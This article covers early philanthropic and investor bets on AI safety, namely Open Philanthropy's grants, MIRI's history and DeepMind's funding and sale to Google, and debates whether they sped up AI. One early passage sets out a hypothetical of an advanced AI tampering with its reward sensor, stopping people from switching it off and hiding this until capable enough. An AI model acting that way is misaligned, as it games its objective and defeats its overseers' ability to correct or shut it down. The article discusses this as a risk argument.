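# Early philanthropic bets on AI safety and their contested long-run effects

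## The donors, the sums and what they hoped to buy

Between the early 2000s and about 2021, a handful of rich people gave or invested money because they feared that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. They wanted more AI safety, meaning research and policy work to prevent large-scale harm from advanced AI, up to human extinction. Some of the money went to small charities and university groups, and some to companies that were building AI: DeepMind, a British firm that Google bought in 2014; OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a nonprofit; and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff started in 2021. All three are now frontier labs, the organisations that build the most capable AI systems, which is a large part of why people still argue about the donations. A donor who helped a safety-minded lab get started may have made AI safer but may also have brought dangerous AI closer.

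### Who worried, and why

In the 2000s the worry about AI rested on an argument, because nobody could point to a dangerous system. Engineers might build a machine that outperforms people at most kinds of thinking, but give it a goal that only roughly captures what they want. The better the machine became at pursuing that goal, the more the mismatch would matter. Holden Karnofsky gave an example in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). A reinforcement learning system learns to increase a numerical reward, such as the score in an Atari game. A far more capable system acting in the real world could get the maximum reward by tampering with the sensor that reports it, then stopping anyone from switching the system off. It might pass every test beforehand, because the behaviour would only appear once the system was capable enough to carry it out.

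Few AI researchers spent time on AI safety, and Karnofsky thought their field gave them little incentive to. Two outsiders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, made much of the early case for it. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small charity in Berkeley, and Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was an early backer of both Yudkowsky's institute and DeepMind. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his fortune from Skype, was a sceptic until he spent four hours with Yudkowsky at a San Francisco airport restaurant in March 2009, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023). He later gave to both institutes and bought shares in AI companies. Fortune (2020) listed him as an early backer of OpenAI, but Semafor, which interviewed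 him, reported that he offered to pay for safety research there and put no money in. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, paid for most of a research programme at the Future of Life Institute, a charity that Tallinn co-founded, and then turned to OpenAI. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave through Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker that Karnofsky ran.

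### Hits-based giving

Open Philanthropy published unusually full accounts of its reasoning. In April 2016 it released an essay by Karnofsky. *Hits-Based Giving* starts by comparing two $1 million grants, one certain to prevent 500 early deaths and the other with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Both have an expected value of 500 deaths prevented, so a funder who cares about expected value has no reason to prefer the safe one. Karnofsky also suspected that the best philanthropy works like venture capital, where a few enormous successes make up for many failures, and he was willing to back projects more than 90% likely to fail. His examples of past successes included the Rockefeller Foundation's research on farming, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of the early work on the contraceptive pill.

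A funder who gives this way has to drop some habits that are sensible elsewhere, such as demanding strong evidence before paying, since neglected ideas rarely have any, and waiting for experts to agree. Karnofsky argued that it should also not put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest, because the people who see an overlooked opportunity will often be the funder's own friends. He proposed disclosing such ties to the people making the decision and looking for the best counterarguments. He expected outsiders to see many grants as overconfident and underinformed, and accepted that some would be.

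This makes the policy hard to check from outside, because a run of failures could mean either that the funder has poor judgement or that hits-based giving is working and the hit has not come yet.

There is a second difficulty, and for AI it is the bigger one. In Karnofsky's example the losing branch is that nothing happens. Now give the risky grant a 10% chance of *causing* 5,000 deaths, alongside its 10% chance of preventing 5,000. The expected value drops from 500 to zero. A venture capitalist can lose no more than the stake, but a philanthropist can leave the world worse than before. Not knowing whether an action did good or harm on balance, as opposed to not knowing how much, is called sign uncertainty. Say a donor pays for a safety team at a lab, the team makes a model reliable enough to sell, and the lab spends the proceeds on a more powerful model. The gift has one good effect and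 one possibly bad one, and it is not obvious which is larger. (Philosophers have a more radical version of the worry, cluelessness, on which the distant effects of an act may swamp all the visible ones.)

Karnofsky told funders to consider how much damage a misguided project could do, and he noted that his historical examples showed the size of philanthropy's effects, not whether they were good. But for a grant with a very bad worst case, he mostly advised proceeding carefully and looking harder for objections, which helps only if looking harder can show whether the grant would do more good than harm.

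### The 2016 case for AI

On 6 May 2016 Karnofsky applied these ideas to AI in two posts. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* introduced the term "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. In the other, he argued for spending money to reduce the risks, using the three tests that Open Philanthropy applied to every cause.

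Karnofsky's case for *importance* rested on a forecast that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. He held that number with only moderate confidence, and was much surer that the chance was at least 1%. People in the field use "timelines" to mean estimates of how long it will take to build AI of a given, very high capability. Timelines change what a donor should buy. Someone who expects such AI in fifty years can pay for doctoral students, while someone who expects it in five should deal with the people already building it. Karnofsky chose 20 years because philanthropy is slow enough that even a date that far off is urgent for a funder. He worried about misuse of the technology by authoritarians or terrorists, and about accidents like the one with the reward sensor. He did not think a catastrophic accident was likely, but he thought the stakes were high enough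 that even an unlikely one mattered a great deal.

*Neglectedness* was the easiest case for him to make. Plenty of money was going into AI, but very little of it went toward reducing the risks, and he knew of no private funder besides Musk operating on a similar scale.

His main doubt had long been tractability, because work done decades before a technology exists can easily turn out to be useless. The shorter timelines swayed him, as did conversations that persuaded him there were already technical problems worth working on. Open Philanthropy had also asked 35 AI researchers for their views and spoken to 25 of them. It met fewer strong sceptics than it expected, though a few prominent researchers it suspected of being sceptics declined to talk. Most of those who did talk had not thought much about the subject, so their generally friendly views are weak evidence.

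Karnofsky wrote that it would be easy to do harm while trying to do good, by prompting exaggerated press coverage, premature regulation or a backlash among AI researchers. He ended with six reservations, including that he might be living in an echo chamber and that AI companies might do all the useful safety work themselves. None of the six was that funding safety might speed up AI. The omission is understandable given his other views, since he expected progress in AI to be good on balance and counted slower progress among the drawbacks of regulating too early.

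He did warn that racing institutions might not take sufficient precautions. In a race, each developer moves faster or takes less care for fear of being overtaken. For instance, a lab might cut its planned testing from six months to two after hearing that a rival is about to release. But he treated racing as something the labs might do, and did not ask whether a funder's grants could add to it, which is the question that now dominates the argument over these bets.

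### Four ideas of what money could do

The oldest idea was to pay people outside the labs to work on the problem. MIRI is the main example. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records a grant to it of $3.75 million over three years. Outsiders are free of commercial pressure, but they may spend years on kinds of AI that nobody ends up building. Karnofsky noticed that few staff at the safety charities had real experience in machine learning, and he feared that research done without the support of leading scientists could make the whole subject look unserious. Another danger is that successful safety work can turn into capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful or more useful. For example, a safety technique that makes an AI system do what its operators want also makes it a better product.

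Funders also paid for field-building, which means creating researchers, institutions and careers in a subject instead of buying one specific result. Open Philanthropy relied heavily on this approach. If nobody knows which research will matter, it is useful to have more capable people around when it becomes clear, and Karnofsky thought this would hold even if the early work came to nothing. The value of such a grant depends on what would have happened without it. If a student would have gone into AI safety anyway, a fellowship did little for the field, however brilliant her later papers. Funders also cannot control what people do with their training or their new interest in AI. A student who learns machine learning on a safety fellowship can take a job making models more powerful. In the extreme case, Bostrom's warnings influenced Musk, as Fortune reported, and concern about powerful AI helped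 lead him to co-found OpenAI, another company building it, as a counterweight to Google and DeepMind.

Other money was meant to buy influence inside a lab. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant of $30 million to OpenAI came with a board seat for Karnofsky, and Open Philanthropy (2017) justified the grant more by the partnership than by what the money would fund. The hope was that a board member could argue for safety before the lab made important decisions. But a board member can be outvoted. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if the money did not matter much to OpenAI, then OpenAI gained the endorsement of a funder known for caring about safety. On that view, the donor gives the lab credibility as well as cash, and the credibility may help the lab even if it ignores the donor's advice.

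Tallinn wanted to own part of the companies. "I want to displace money that doesn't care," he told Semafor. The reasoning depends on replaceability, the degree to which other money or people would have filled the same place. If a start-up has ten eager investors for every share it sells, an investor worried about safety can buy some without speeding the company up, because it would have raised the money anyway, and he keeps out someone indifferent to safety. If nobody else wanted the shares, he has paid for AI development that would not otherwise have happened.

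The plan looks safest where money is plentiful, but it also achieves least there, because indifferent investors can buy in at the next round and a small holding gives little control. In a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, Tallinn put his fund's stake in DeepMind at about 1%. Even as he invested in Anthropic, he was uneasy that one more lab could add to the competition, telling Semafor "this is proliferation". By 2023 he had concluded that the whole strategy had failed.

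### The sums

Five transactions show how the funding varied in size and form. Other funding included Musk's gifts to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy's grants to university researchers and policy institutes, and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX's purchase of Anthropic shares.

| Year | Donor or investor | Recipient | Sum or share | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2014 | Tallinn's investment fund | DeepMind | About 1% of the company | Equity |
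| 2015 | Musk, with a smaller part from Open Philanthropy | Researchers, through the Future of Life Institute | Musk paid for most of a three-year programme | Gift |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million over three years | Grant with board seat |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $3.75 million over three years | Gift |
| 2021 | Tallinn as lead investor, with others | Anthropic | $124 million for the whole round | Equity |

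These amounts were tiny compared with what companies and investors were spending. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts corporate investment in AI worldwide at $25.4 billion in 2015, $53.7 billion in 2017 and $360.7 billion in 2021. One year of the OpenAI grant, $10 million, was about 0.019% of the 2017 total, and Anthropic's first funding round was about 0.034% of the 2021 total.

The comparison is rough and errs in both directions. Stanford HAI's figures include takeovers of existing companies, which may not fund any new research, and they cover AI businesses of every kind, most of which were nowhere near the frontier. But because the figures count only deals, they miss most of what large companies spend on their own laboratories, as Our World in Data's *Private investment in AI by region* (2026) warns about the private-investment part of the same data. The budgets of the few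 labs trying to build the most capable systems would be a better comparison, and the donors' money would look much larger beside them.

By 2026 the gap was very large. AI start-ups raised $102 billion in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). At that rate, they raised $30 million about every 39 minutes. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (2026) that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX were on course to spend up to a combined $828 billion that year on data centres, chips and other capital goods.

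The early bets could still have mattered, but the totals were too small to have had an effect, good or bad, through volume alone. Anyone who thinks these donors sped AI up, or made it safer, has to hold that a little money did a lot because it came early or went to the right place. That looks most plausible for Anthropic, which raised $65 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026), more than 500 times its first round of $124 million. Without that first round, the company might not have existed. But if another investor would have put in the same money a month later, Tallinn's decision to lead the round changed little besides who owned the shares.

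## Donations to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

MIRI was the earliest of these bets. It spent less than $8 million a year through 2025, and in 2020 it gave up on its most ambitious research. Yet its founder influenced the early history of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, either directly or through people he convinced.

### From building AI to making it safe

Yudkowsky founded the organisation in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. At first he wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because he assumed that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. He decided he had been wrong when he looked into how to give a machine good goals, and around 2003 the institute turned to what he called "Friendly AI". Researchers now mostly call the problem alignment, which means getting an AI system to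 pursue the goals its makers intend.

For several years the institute mainly spread the idea. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of essays on clear thinking, known as the Sequences, whose readers gathered on the website LessWrong. From 2006 the institute also ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, with funding from Thiel.

Thiel's reasons for donating are unclear. After watching him speak at the Summit, Karnofsky thought that Thiel disagreed with the institute. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, while the institute expected advanced AI to be catastrophic by default. Karnofsky guessed that Thiel might be giving to support the conference or to get people interested in ambitious technology. If so, the institute's most famous early donor was not really betting on AI safety.

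Two years after his four-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, Tallinn defended the institute to Karnofsky in an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published. He quoted a Google developer who had told a conference in Oxford that anyone building AI should listen to Yudkowsky, and he valued the Summit as a place to discuss such ideas. He still hoped to see more research, and he wanted practical devices such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if its behaviour strayed from what its makers expected.

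### Karnofsky's critique

Karnofsky took the risks of AI seriously long before he would recommend the institute. In 2010, when he was running the charity evaluator GiveWell, he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and upsides but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors (GiveWell 2010). In 2012 he explained why on LessWrong, a forum used by the institute's supporters.

Karnofsky asked readers to suppose that the institute succeeded in designing an AI with a friendly goal, formally proved that the goal was safe, had 100 of the world's best-qualified people check the proof, and switched the machine on. He put the chance of catastrophe at over 90%, because the proof might contain a mistake or be sound but use the wrong definition of safety, and nobody could have tested the design first.

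He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of machine, a tool rather than an agent. Google Maps is a tool because it scores possible routes and shows the user the best one. An agent would choose a route the same way, but then carry out the plan itself. Nearly all software worked as a tool, so he saw no reason why very advanced AI could not. He also doubted that theory written so far ahead of the technology would apply to it. He expected the institute's work to make no difference, but thought that if it did, it would raise the risk of extinction by encouraging people to build agents.

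Karnofsky also worried about the organisation itself. In 2009, when its budget was $541,080, someone stole $118,803 from it. Its staff seemed to believe they were unusually rational, but they lacked the achievements he would expect of such people and spent much of their time on blog posts and rationality training. He rejected supporters' argument that the stakes were so high that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. His later essay on hits-based giving did not really reverse this view, because a project with a 5% chance of success is very different from one whose chances nobody can tell from zero.

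Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new executive director, read a draft of Karnofsky's post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, and largely agreed with it. He thought the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had never answered clearly in writing. In the comments under the post, he described repairs as basic as consolidating the bank accounts and having several people check them. When he phoned the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked them for advice. Yudkowsky wrote that he had lacked the ability to run the organisation and had known it, and that donations had kept it alive until it found someone who could.

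Yudkowsky held his position on tools, arguing that calling a system a tool does little to simplify the mathematics of a safe design. Another commenter, a system administrator, wrote that once one of his programs answers questions reliably, he lets it act on the answers with as little human input as possible, because approving each step is a nuisance. He anticipated what AI labs would do. In late 2025, a MIRI employee commenting under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* pointed out that many labs let their systems write and deploy code on their own.

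Karnofsky had considered that people might build agents anyway to win a race. He argued that the remedy would then be to stop them from launching unsafe agents, since people in such a hurry were unlikely to stop and apply a theory of friendliness. MIRI reached a similar position eleven years later.

### Why Open Philanthropy paid despite its doubts

The institute sold the Summit in December 2012, took its present name a month later and moved to full-time mathematical research. It was still improvising in October 2013, when Karnofsky asked who was doing what. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records Yudkowsky's reply that he needed to describe the open problems in Friendly AI as fast as possible, possibly posting the first draft on Facebook.

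MIRI called the resulting programme Agent Foundations. It rested on the idea that nobody can guarantee how a very capable reasoner will behave without first being able to say what good reasoning is, and existing theory had gaps. For example, standard probability theory gives the claim that the trillionth digit of pi is a 7 a probability of 0 or 1, because the answer is already fixed. Someone who has not done the calculation should say about 10%, but there was no good general account of how to make such guesses.

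MIRI's best-known result, logical induction, works like a market in which traders bet on mathematical statements, and the price of each bet serves as the statement's probability. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. These prices settle on sensible values well before anyone can prove or disprove the statements.

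Another problem was how an AI could reason about machines like itself. An AI that designs its own successor needs grounds for trusting that successor. But by Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system of the usual kind cannot prove that everything it proves is true, so an AI that reasons in such a system cannot prove that a successor using the same rules will reach only true conclusions.

In 2016 Open Philanthropy assessed whether MIRI's research was worth funding. It asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed them, though not every reviewer saw every paper, and a programme officer spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. Two of the advisers, Dario Amodei and Christopher Olah, later co-founded Anthropic. The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy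 compared the five results together to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. However, one paper, on machines reasoning about themselves, impressed its outside reviewer.

More damagingly, the advisers strongly agreed that MIRI's research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data and is the method the leading labs use today. Karnofsky's case for urgency was based partly on that scenario.

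The papers reviewed may not have shown MIRI at its best, because Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff to see what an extra hire would add. MIRI had also predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they lacked the time to absorb the ideas. That may well be true, but it leaves donors with no quick way to tell good work from bad.

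Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI anywhere from nothing to $1.5 million a year and settled on $500,000 for one year. It made the grant because it thought its own judgement might be wrong and because it wanted more people, with more varied views, working on the alignment problem. It also wanted to reward MIRI for describing that problem in detail as early as 2001, and for the time its staff had put into the review. However, it believed that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had made some mainstream researchers less willing to work on safety. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest to date.

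About a year later, Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years. By then it had received a very positive review of logical induction from a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation. No outside academic had reviewed that result in 2016, because MIRI had not yet written it up. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the field, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement. On balance, its advisers' views still left it sceptical.

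Open Philanthropy concluded only that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable. A hits-based funder should care more about one well-qualified enthusiast than about a lukewarm average, even though a funder who keeps asking may eventually find one. The bigger problem is that the review, as Open Philanthropy described it, mostly concerned technical quality and did much less to resolve the advisers' doubt about whether excellent work of this kind would make AI safer.

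### The research that failed

In 2017 MIRI began looking for a way to build powerful AI whose thinking its makers could follow, and it kept most of the results private. Today's AI is instead trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a neural network to reduce its errors. The resulting network may work very well, but nobody designed its inner workings or fully understands them.

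MIRI feared that publishing its work would speed up progress towards superintelligence, according to the employee commenting under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*. Outsiders could no longer review the work as they had in 2016, but the grants still grew. Open Philanthropy recommended $2.65 million over two years in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, and another $7.7 million over two years in 2020. Including a small 2018 grant for retraining programmers, its grants to MIRI since 2016 totalled about $14.8 million, roughly half of what it gave OpenAI in a single grant.

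MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) announced the end of the project. Nate Soares, then executive director, wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether the theory was wrong, the problem too hard or the execution poor. Some staff left. Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to the institute that same year.

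MIRI had kept publishing other work, including *Embedded Agency* and infra-Bayesianism. *Embedded Agency* is about reasoners that are part of the world they reason about. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses being considered. The employee called Agent Foundations a "slam dunk" because its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI. When asked on the forum how MIRI could tell which projects had succeeded, the employee did not name any AI system that anyone had made safer with those ideas.

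### The turn to public campaigning

MIRI changed direction again in 2023. Its leaders had lost hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and after the release of ChatGPT they found the public and politicians more receptive than they had expected. MIRI now aims to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

The best-known product of this phase is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that building a superintelligence with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. The book reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list, and reviews were sharply divided. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) reported that members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking, but added that it was too early to judge the book's effect with confidence. The report comes from an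 interested party and describes private conversations.

Commenters on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* quote Clara Collier's review in the magazine Asterisk, which objected that MIRI's argument had hardly changed since 2008, when Yudkowsky was imagining hand-coded AI and did not expect much from neural networks. She thought modern systems might pick up human values because they learn from text that people wrote. A MIRI employee replied that the argument had never depended on the type of AI. In the employee's view, any system capable enough to transform the world is very hard to make safe, and harder still if nobody designed its inner workings. The value of early donations to MIRI depends largely on who is right, because if Collier is, they funded a theory about a kind of AI that nobody built.

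Donors have kept funding MIRI through the change. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, more than MIRI spends in a year. Through the OpenAI grant, his fortune also helped fund one of the frontier labs that MIRI now campaigns to stop.

| Year | MIRI's spending | Large gifts that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $0.54 million (budget) | |
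| 2015 | $1.65 million | |
| 2016 | $1.8–2 million (forecast) | $500,000 from Open Philanthropy |
| 2020 | $7.7 million | $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy |
| 2022 | $5.4 million | |
| 2025 | About $7.1 million | |
| 2026 | About $8 million (forecast) | $10 million from Moskovitz, $2.9 million from an anonymous donor |

### The people it influenced

MIRI probably had its largest effects through people it did not employ. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that MIRI's early conversations with Karnofsky's staff contributed to their decision to make AI a focus area. MIRI also gave substantial early support to the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, and to SPARC, a summer programme for gifted students. Some of MIRI's researchers moved to other safety groups, including Buck Shlegeris, who helped found Redwood Research. Nobody knows how many of these people would have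 discovered AI safety without MIRI, but there were few other places to learn about it in the 2000s.

The same influence reached people who wanted to build AI. Tallinn met Amodei through MIRI, Semafor reported, and later led Anthropic's first funding round. In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Altman called him "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, a phrase Alton also quotes in *The end is nigh*.

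Parts of this are accurate. Yudkowsky did help introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder. Altman is a good source on his own reasons for starting OpenAI, but he was only one of its founders, and Musk, another founder, had been listening to Bostrom. Altman was also running a company that Yudkowsky considered a threat to everyone alive, which gave him a motive to assign some of the responsibility to his critic.

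Altman's claim that Yudkowsky did more than anyone to bring AGI closer is much harder to believe. Yudkowsky did not invent the methods behind modern AI, and by Collier's account he was sceptical of neural networks for years. Altman would be right only if DeepMind and OpenAI brought AGI much closer than Google and everyone else would have without them, and if neither lab could have started without Yudkowsky. Even then, MIRI's donors might not be to blame, since he might have written the same essays without a salary. But he credited their donations with keeping the institute going while he wrote the Sequences, so they share some responsibility for his influence.

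Yudkowsky could hardly take the remark as praise, given what he expects superintelligence to do. He has publicly blamed Musk, saying that the people worried about AI were cooperating until the launch of OpenAI ended that. Some of his readers remember him going further and admitting that his main achievement was to get people interested in AI and help create both labs, though they are speaking from memory. Others think he is too gloomy about his own record. They argue that without him, AGI might have come from a finance firm, or from a big technology company that cared much less about the danger.

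## Early investment in DeepMind by people worried about AI

DeepMind's founders met their first investor at MIRI's conference. Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former video-game designer from London, started the company in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. They wanted to build AGI when AI could barely recognise a cat in a photograph, and very few investors would consider funding this.

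The fullest account of what followed is Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a biography of Hassabis that draws on more than thirty hours of interviews with him and on conversations with about a hundred other people. Mallaby plainly admires Hassabis, which may bias his account of how much the company owed to others.

### Thiel's money

Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel, according to *Book Review*, an essay on the biography in the newsletter Millicosm. Hodson reports in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation to the August 2010 Summit, and gave a lecture there mainly as a pretext for a minute with Thiel. Thiel was a keen chess player, so Hassabis talked to him about the balance between the bishop and the knight and saved his pitch for the next day, at Thiel's house.

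Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund, paid about $2 million for half of DeepMind. At an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, Mallaby called this amount derisory but said Hassabis had "no plan B" because nobody else was crazy enough to invest.

Even Founders Fund almost didn't invest. The company's insistence on staying in London put off most of the partners. Luke Nosek, who had championed the firm's investment in SpaceX and was looking for the next Musk, offered to fly over for the board meetings, Mallaby told Ferriss in the interview *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*. It also helped that Thiel disliked deciding by vote. He thought voting would fill the portfolio with companies nobody objected to, so he let a partner with enough conviction go ahead.

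None of this looks like a bet on AI safety. People worried about AI supplied the conference and the introduction, but the money that was hardest to replace came from Thiel, who wanted AGI sooner. He had told the 2009 Summit that his biggest fear was that the Singularity, the point at which machines start improving themselves very rapidly, would take too long to arrive.

### Tallinn's and Musk's stakes

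Tallinn's fund invested in DeepMind's series B and series C rounds, but not in the series A, its first large round. He has himself corrected the description, sometimes repeated, of him as a founding backer alongside Thiel. The fund's stake of about 1% was worth around $6.5 million at the price Google later paid. Semafor reported that Tallinn also served on DeepMind's board.

Tallinn put over $100 million in total into more than 100 start-ups, including DeepMind. He wanted to displace investors who were indifferent to AI's risks, and he wanted the people building AI to listen to him. He also enjoyed being involved. In April 2026 he told the physicist Steve Hsu, host of the podcast Manifold, that his first ten years in AI safety had been fascinating, partly because he got to take part in "crazy-sounding startups" that made surprising progress.

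Tallinn's investment probably added to DeepMind's funds more than it displaced other investors' money, because the company seems to have had too few willing investors. As the rounds grew, the other partners at Founders Fund kept asking what the product would be. Hassabis thought that anyone who asked this had not understood AGI, which would change every product. Nosek promised that the firm would lead the series C, but at the last minute it decided only to contribute. By late 2012 Thiel considered the company too expensive and too mainstream, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about the biography. Investors indifferent to AI risk were therefore already backing away when Tallinn arrived, and his 1% stake is unlikely to have determined whether the company survived.

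Musk bought shares too. He and Hassabis met because Thiel had funded them both. Musk said his rockets were the most important project in the world, because a colony on Mars would give humanity somewhere to go if things went wrong on Earth. Hassabis replied that an AI could build its own rocket and follow him there. According to Mallaby, Musk said after a long silence that he wanted to do AI as well.

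Musk's talk about his investment in DeepMind may have affected the company more than the investment itself. He boasted of it to Google co-founder Larry Page, and the LessWrong *Book review* suggests this helped prompt Google to buy DeepMind. But Page's father had studied neural networks, and Page had long wanted Google to be an AI company, so he might well have found DeepMind without Musk.

### The safety terms of the Google sale

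At first almost no one was willing to invest in DeepMind, but by 2013 Facebook, Google and Elon Musk all wanted to buy it. Facebook offered more than Google. Over dinner, Hassabis tested Mark Zuckerberg's enthusiasm for AI by bringing up augmented reality and 3D printing, found him just as excited about those, and lost interest in selling to Facebook. Musk did not have the computers DeepMind needed. Google did, and it bought the company in January 2014 for about $650 million.

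Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that DeepMind and Google had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers had drawn up. Under the agreement, a panel called the Ethics Board would take control of the core technology if DeepMind ever built AGI. Google could not, for example, decide on its own to put the system into its products. Another source said that all three founders sat on the board.

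On paper, this was a remarkable concession from a company paying $650 million for DeepMind. But the contract was secret, and in 2019 DeepMind still refused to answer detailed questions about it, so outsiders could not tell whether anyone was keeping to it. It also covered only AGI, "whenever it may be created", which left Google a lot of freedom with the less capable systems that would come first. Any dispute about whether a system counted as AGI would have arisen when the most money was at stake.

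DeepMind's attempt to bring in outside advisers went badly. It held a safety board meeting at SpaceX and invited Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. According to Mallaby, the two men listened to DeepMind's plans, then double-crossed Hassabis by using what they had heard to help start OpenAI as a rival to Google's lab.

DeepMind's health division gives some idea of how its other promises held up inside Google. Suleyman set up an independent panel to review the division's work with British hospitals, and wrote in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services. Mike Bracken, a panel member, quit in late 2017 because he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than to real oversight, according to people who knew of the events. The panel's chair disagreed, pointing out that members could speak publicly. In November 2018 Google announced that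 it was absorbing the division, which the panel couldn't prevent because it had no power over who owned it. The partner hospitals got three days' notice, though DeepMind said that no contract would move without their consent.

Hassabis and Suleyman also tried to get the whole company out of Google. They persuaded Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards making DeepMind independent, and lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to agree, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*. Google kept the company. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google merged DeepMind with its other AI laboratory, Google Brain, and had the combined group work on catching up, which Hassabis described to Mallaby as "war".

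More recently, *Why I left Google DeepMind* described its author's attempt to hold the lab to its commitment not to support killer robots, at a time when the Pentagon was pressing AI companies for deals without that restriction. The author asked many senior people with reputations for caring about AI ethics and safety to help, and nearly all declined.

It is hard to say how much better an independent DeepMind would have done. Mallaby estimates that Google put nearly $10 billion into DeepMind's research over the decade after the sale. An independent lab would have had to raise that money itself, and investors who could provide that much might have wanted products even sooner than Google did.

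### Would DeepMind have existed anyway?

Critics can argue that these investments led fairly directly to a race between AI labs. People who feared AGI ran the conference where DeepMind found its funding, and some of them later bought shares. The company hired many of the best researchers early, and in 2016 its program AlphaGo beat a world champion at Go about a decade earlier than experts had expected. DeepMind's success and its sale to Google alarmed Musk, who helped start a second lab.

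The usual defence is that the founders would have found the money elsewhere. Hassabis had wanted to build AI since he was about 17, and Mallaby thinks he started a company because he could not do the work at a university, where he would have been happy. At least one other investor was a candidate, an eccentric financier named David Gammon who described AGI as a search for "God's algorithm". Mallaby's remark about having no plan B counts against this defence, but it describes 2010. Three years later, Google, Facebook and Musk all wanted to own the company. If Thiel had said no, the most likely result would have been a delay of two or three years, perhaps with Hassabis and Legg working inside a large company from the start. This is a guess, but it fits the record better than the idea that nobody would ever have funded the research.

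Even a short delay could matter if it gave safety researchers more time. But Thiel, who did not want a delay, would bear most of the responsibility for preventing one. Tallinn invested only a small amount, after the company was already running. The criticism applies more to MIRI than to Tallinn, since Hassabis met Thiel through MIRI's conference and its founder.

Defenders also argue that backers like Tallinn made DeepMind's leaders take safety more seriously. The evidence for this is thin, mainly because the leaders were already worried. In a 2009 lecture, Legg predicted superintelligence by 2030 and said it might be impossible to control. Mallaby believes that Hassabis sincerely cares about safety and traces this to a fairly religious upbringing. Suleyman was the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for an ethics board. As a sympathetic director, Tallinn may have strengthened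 their position, but their concern does not seem to have come from him.

DeepMind's sincere concern about AI did not set it apart much. Mallaby notes that all the early labs began with people saying that they must not destroy humanity. Tallinn told Hsu that leaders who admit the danger can hire more easily, because many of the best researchers also believe in it. He thinks many of the leaders are sincere, but their warnings would help them recruit even if they were not. An investor known for worrying about AI might therefore help a lab hire, and so move faster, without changing how it behaves.

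Hassabis had a plan in which building AGI quickly would have made it safer. He hoped to gather the best researchers in one team, like the Manhattan Project, and build a comfortable lead. Near the end, the team would stop development and use its lead to work on safety. For instance, a lab two years ahead could spend most of that time testing its system without anyone overtaking it. If the plan had worked, early investment in DeepMind would look like one of the best things a donor worried about AI ever did.

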